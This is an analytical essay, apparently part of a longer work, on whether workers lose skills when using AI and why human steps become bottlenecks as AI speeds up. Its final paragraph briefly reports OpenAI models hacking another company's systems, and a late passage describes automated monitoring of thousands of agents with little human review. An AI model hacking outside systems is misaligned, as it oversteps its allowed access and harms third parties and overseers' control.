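The best evidence that workers learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company introducing an AI assistant that suggested what to say to customers. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's most successful agents. Agents who used it resolved about 15% more problems on average. Novices gained the most, while the most skilled agents got no significant help, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that describes an earlier version of the study.

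When the software occasionally failed, agents who had been using the assistant were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that their unaided ability had improved. But the company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, and occasional outages are a less reliable way to measure skill than a planned test.

Other studies have found that AI reduces the difference between novices and experts. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites one in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. AI can reduce this difference without bringing people's own skill any closer to its own. Suppose a novice scores 50 alone and 75 with AI, an expert scores 80 alone and 82 with AI, and the AI scores 85. Using AI cuts the difference between the two people from 30 points to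 7, but if neither has learned anything, the AI still leads them by 35 and 5 points when they work alone.

Even when novices learn, as the support agents apparently did, they learn what the best agents already knew. An assistant that passes on experts' habits can bring weak workers up to the experts' level, but it doesn't make the experts better.

In other jobs, the gains disappeared when the AI was taken away. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science but could not keep up their performance without it. The study's researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton.

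AI does not always help the weakest most, either. When small business owners in Kenya got advice from GPT-4, those who were already doing well improved their results and those who were struggling did worse. One explanation, from *Verified, not generated*, is that AI tends to level people's performance when its output is reliable, but users who have to decide which advice to follow need judgement that novices often lack.

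### Two AI tutors in school mathematics

In a field experiment published in *PNAS* in 2025, Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with only their usual notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers. They then took an exam without AI.

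| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice scores but left them worse prepared for the exam. The tutor largely avoided this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores, but they learned no more than students who had no AI. All the students came from one school, and each exam followed soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show the effects of using either kind of AI for a year.

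Experiments with adults have produced a similar loss in about 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems and let some of them consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

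The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this first experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that screen by asking the AI. The control group therefore lost many more people than the AI group, and probably more of its weakest members. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, screened everyone before any of them used AI. The difference shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

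Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to subtract fractions. More likely, the AI users had missed some practice and become less willing to struggle with a problem. They also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

Suitable help from AI can improve mathematical ability. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group given tutors' hints.

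### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior. All used the programming language Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

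The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The largest difference was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so they switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of the participants' screens.

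The main weaknesses are the small sample and the timing of the quiz, which came minutes after the tasks. The participants also received a flat fee and didn't need to know Trio for a job. A programmer who needed it every day might go back and learn what she had missed.

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a survey of 58 studies of AI in programming education. About two-thirds of the studies reported that students who relied too much on AI learned only superficially. The paper also cites research in which struggling novices who used AI often finished with an "illusion of competence", believing they had done better than they had. Such students are unlikely to notice that they need more practice.

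### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system was then active on some days and not on others.

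In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The true fall is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

But the clinics had changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking. A doctor who hurries will miss more adenomas even if her skill has not changed.

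A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not confirm the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

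| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, they found only slightly more than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. The unadjusted average rose more because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase. The experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed between phases.

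The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to having help, and their attention could recover once they had to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support, which suggests that expectation alone can lower performance.

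In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had lost some skill and the AI only partly made up for it. Or perhaps busier clinics and different patients lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a real loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

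Longer studies are more reassuring but hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved faster. But doctors might improve over three years for many reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

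### What AI could not pass on in a laboratory

Some skills are hard to put into words, which limits how much of them a chatbot can teach. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025.

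Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did get further into the procedures, reaching all but one of the 22 steps more often than the internet-only group.

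The AI group had AI throughout, so the trial measured what they could do with it rather than what they had learned. Participants could follow step-by-step instructions to grow cells, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI helped less with a task that required it to analyse genetic sequences, because the models often made mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement after seeing it.

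Novices gained far more on work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the laboratory, but better instructions would not replace practice at handling equipment.

### Why answers teach less than hints

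Someone who gets an answer from AI can skip the practice of recalling what she knows, trying something, and finding and fixing her mistake. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and programmers had to correct the misunderstanding before they could go on. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group without AI did so much better on questions about errors.

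They also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
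| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. Mental effort seems to have mattered more than time. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored no better.

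These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better at programming to begin with.

The second fractions experiment has the same problem. People who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people who had access to the AI and chose not to use it solved 89%. They had no more help than the control group, so they were probably more able or more determined. Differences in ability or determination probably also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, although the groups did about equally well on the initial test.

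The school experiment is better evidence that hints themselves make a difference, because the researchers assigned each student a kind of AI. But the tutor differed from the ordinary chatbot in more than its hints, because it also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

The support agents seem to be an exception, because they received ready-made replies and still learned. This is possibly because each suggestion was an example of how a good agent would handle the problem. Agents had to read it, decide whether to use it and see how the customer reacted, and they could do this many times a day. A student who copies the solution to a problem and moves on gets much less practice.

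### If the tool is always there

One reply is that losing a skill does no harm if the tool is always available. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly, because they have calculators. On this view, it doesn't matter if the gap between AI and unaided people grows, since almost nobody will work unaided, and people can spend their effort on more useful skills.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey, finds that some programmers read technical documentation less often when they use AI and learn fewer programming languages, or learn them less thoroughly. But they are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. That may be a sensible exchange if AI now handles the details of each language.

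Calculators are a poor comparison for tools that make mistakes, because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and its users rarely need to check it. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an experienced person using it corrects 6 of its 10 errors but changes 1 correct answer to a wrong one. Together they score 95. If her skill fades until she corrects only 2 errors and changes 3 correct answers to wrong ones, their score falls to 89, which is worse than the AI alone, even though she has had the AI the whole time.

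The reply becomes stronger as AI improves. If the AI were right in 99 cases out of 100, even a perfect checker could add only one percentage point, so losing her skill would barely change the average score. But she would also have become almost useless, which was one of the two problems Musk hoped merging would solve. And if that one error could kill a patient, someone would still need the skill to catch it.

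People may not need all their current skills to judge an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exactly how to write each line of code will matter less, while reading code, finding errors and understanding the main concepts will remain important. But people may learn to find errors largely by making their own. In their experiment, the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would most need to supervise it.

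Experienced workers can rely for a while on what they learned before AI, but beginners can't. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* points out that AI makes beginners look most capable just when they are least able to check its work. The support assistant learned from the company's best agents. If new agents only pass on its suggestions, fewer will become good enough to notice its mistakes or to teach the next version anything new.

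## Which side improves faster, and where human work becomes the slow step

Even people who lose no skill by working with AI can fall behind if AI improves faster than they do. By the main measures, AI is improving very fast and brain implants slowly. Someone who uses AI benefits from each better model, but the parts of the job she does herself take about as long as before. Those parts take up most of the time once AI has sped up everything else.

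### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours. AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

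In January 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

In March, METR (2026) explained a correction that had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is now about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

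Newer models have gone beyond what these tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January update take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. In October, Metavert found that METR's results page had not been updated since May 2026.

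The growth rate depends on the starting date. METR's January figures show the horizon doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. Anthropic's estimate of a doubling roughly every four months implies a factor of 8. The rate also depends on the tasks used. With METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

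METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR timed had little context, like new employees. METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole. Because METR tested AI by itself, the time horizon measures how fast AI alone is improving, not whether people working with AI are improving just as fast.

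Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit of computing about 3 times as effective. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. All three figures are uncertain, and another estimate for algorithms is 6 instead of 3, which would double the total. Ten times the computing power also does not make an AI system ten times as capable. If each further improvement takes exponentially more computing, tenfold growth a year would produce only linear progress.

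### How fast implants are improving and spreading

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reported that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, about 10% a year, a tenfold increase takes 23 years. Newer microscopes can record far more neurons at once in mice, but usually only after researchers have altered the neurons to glow when active, so they do little to improve human implants.

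Few people have an implant of the kind Musk has in mind. Neuralink had one participant in January 2024, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, including some who may have enrolled but not received an implant. The growth rate looks high because the count started at one. Even if the number doubled every year, it would take 15 years to reach a million.

One trend counts neurons and the other measures the length of tasks, so the ratio of seven years to four months doesn't mean that AI improves about 20 times as fast as implants. As with electrode counts, recording ten times as many neurons doesn't let anyone convey ten times as much.

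With the number of neurons growing by 10% a year, implants could keep pace with AI only if these small increases produced very large increases in what a person can do. Neuralink's results don't show gains that large, since its best published cursor score rose by only 19% in more than two years.

The contrast matters much less for the tool version of merging. A person who uses an AI assistant can switch to a better model the day it comes out, so her tools improve as fast as AI does. Whether she keeps up then depends on how much of the job she still does herself.

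### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job brings smaller and smaller benefits, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. In the usual form of his law,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the job that a person still does, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI can take over all but 20 of them, so that s is 0.2. The table compares a person working with AI to a process in which AI does everything, including the person's 20 hours:

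| Speed-up of AI's part (k) | Hours for person with AI | Speed-up | Person's share of the time | Hours for AI alone | AI alone is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 3.6 times | 71% | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 20.8 | 4.8 times | 96% | 1 | 21 times |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 5.0 times | Over 99% | 0.1 | 201 times |

The person and the AI together can never work more than 5 times as fast as the person did alone, because she still has to do her 20 hours of work. As AI gets faster, the pair also gets slightly faster, but the AI's lead over it grows without limit.

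Amdahl's law also provides a better argument for implants than Musk gave. Once AI does its part 100 times as fast, a further tenfold speed-up saves less than an hour, while doubling the speed of the person's part saves ten hours and raises the overall speed-up from 4.8 to 9.3 times. So the better AI gets, the more it helps to speed up the human. But the person's 20 hours probably consist mostly of reading and deciding, which an implant would hardly speed up if the limit is in the brain.

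The comparison assumes that AI can do the person's part well. Being 21 times as fast helps little if the person's 20 hours were what made the work good. The agents whose research papers reviewers rejected finished in six days without help, but that doesn't make them better than researchers who took months and had better judgement.

### Whether AI speeds up programmers

Programming is a good test of the law because AI now does so much of it and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in a later METR experiment on real projects, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had known for five years on average,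 according to the study's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether they could use the AI tools of early 2025 on each task. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first experiment, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI. The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time. Either result could be due to chance.

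METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some of the most enthusiastic AI users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

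Other methods give larger but less reliable estimates of the gains. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures cover only tasks on which people used the agent, and saving time is different from producing more value. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that might have taken days by hand, but she might never have built it without AI. When METR asked 349 technical workers about value instead of speed, they estimated on average that AI had roughly doubled the value of their work.

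### Code review as the slow step

Writing code is only part of producing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. These figures fit Amdahl's law if coding became 2.8 times as fast and made up about 36% of the work. But developers may also have written more code for each release, so the fit doesn't prove that the law explains the figures.

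A study of one mid-sized software company shows where the extra code piled up. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set developers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. The technology chief and his colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

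By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Comparing developers only with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues more cautiously estimate that AI accounts for a gain of about 1.5 times. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, which fits METR's first result, since the developers in that study were working on mature projects.

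The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The reviews changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Each person therefore did about as much careful review as before, much as Amdahl's law assumes. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9).

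The company avoided the full slowdown by dropping human review for many changes. When people did review AI-written changes, merging took about 20% longer from the first human review than it did for other changes of similar size. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality seems not to have collapsed, although this measure would not capture undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain.

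Spending on AI rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly spending on the main coding tool at one company rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The spending figures exclude another tool that the company was phasing out, so the true increase was probably smaller. The company also had no limit on AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using AI, so the gains may be larger than most companies can expect.

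Human review is also declining in some open-source projects run by AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For those that did, the share reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That difference disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the changes, so a few prolific people may explain it. Among "fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many agents at once, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

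Using AI to review code may not solve the problem of keeping up with AI-driven code volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that it does. In that survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% to 23% let it produce review comments on its own. The study can't establish cause and effect, and its interviews suggest that reviewers may turn to AI because they are already overloaded.

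### AI companies automating their own research

AI companies are trying to automate their own work, so they may show how far the share done by humans can fall. But they report most of the figures themselves, and they benefit from appearing to be ahead.

Anthropic says its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

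METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research someone gets done when she produces eight times as much code. Suppose she used to spend half her time coding, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, she could do only twice as much research and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase rules out such a strict bottleneck, so researchers must be doing things differently, for example by running analyses that would once have taken too long to program.

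Kwa uses a standard economic formula that allows for this, and calculates that eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). He lowers his central estimate to about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps most with the least important code. If AI's code is also nearly twice as wordy as a person's, the gain falls to about 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

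The computing power available for experiments also limits how fast research can go. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt under which making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI progress by only 1.8 times. Even a laboratory with no human researchers would have to wait for its experiments to run.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of it under close human direction. Claude did not work without people in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says the company drew on internal records such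 as Slack messages. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" which, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If people have to step in that often, they can't leave many agents unattended for a whole day.

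### Shrinking the human share

The ceiling in Amdahl's law holds only while the human share stays the same. If the person in the example did 2 hours of the work instead of 20, the ceiling would rise from a 5-fold speedup to a 50-fold one. If AI did its part 100 times as fast, the pair would finish about 34 times as fast as the person alone.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI is taking over parts of research that used to need human judgement. It collected 129 moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, then asked different models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic points out that this isn't a fair contest, because it picked moments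 when the human choice left room for improvement. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The method also did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

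Giving people a smaller share of the work would bring a human-AI pair closer to AI's speed, but mostly by reducing the person's influence on the result. If people cut their part from 20 hours to 2, either AI takes over the decisions and checks that filled the other 18 hours, or nobody does them. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too.

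Removing people also means relying on AI to check the work. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The review would have helped, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but it would not have caught the other two-thirds.

### Supervising many agents

A person who directs several AI agents on different jobs doesn't have to wait while they work. In the 100-hour job with k = 10, she spends 20 hours on her own part and the AI takes 8 hours. If she spends those 8 hours on another job, she can finish a job every 20 hours instead of every 28. That raises her output to the ceiling of 5 times its original level. More agents can raise it further only if each job needs less than 20 hours of her attention.

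Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. Automated systems monitored them and flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. About 50 of those records, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People can step in when the monitoring finds something serious, but they depend almost entirely on AI to decide what is serious.

The best reply to Amdahl's law is that people can take on bigger jobs instead of doing the same job faster. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about computers in 1988. Suppose the person again spends 20 hours setting goals and judging results, but now gives the AI 80 hours to work at 100 times human speed. The AI does 8,000 hours' worth of human work, which brings the project's total to 8,020. AI alone would do 10,000 hours' worth in the same 100 hours, so its lead over the person and AI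 together is only about 1.25 times, instead of 21.

This works only if her 20 hours of judgement are enough for a project 80 times as large and the extra work is worth doing. Sometimes the extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Kwa says his colleagues also use AI to write a lot of barely useful code, such as a program to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project. Eighty times as many experiments will rarely be 80 times as valuable, especially if nobody has time to think about the results.

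### Human steps that people choose to keep

Some human steps remain because people want them, even where AI could do the work. A court may insist on a human judge, a patient may insist on a human surgeon, and a company may require an engineer to approve any change to its payment system. If every competitor must keep the same step, an AI system working alone can't gain an advantage, because nobody is allowed to use it that way.

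People can also slow the rest of the process to a pace they can handle. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's blog post, describes a software project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. The developer and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

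As AI improves, keeping a human step puts a company further behind rivals that drop it. In the 100-hour example, the step adds 18 hours when k is 10 and nearly 20 hours when k is 100, so the company takes 2.8 times as long as such a rival in the first case and 21 times as long in the second. The company studied by He and colleagues had no rule against merging code that only AI had reviewed, and within months of the company setting its target, AI was reviewing more of its pull requests than people were.

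AI companies face the same choice about their own research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.
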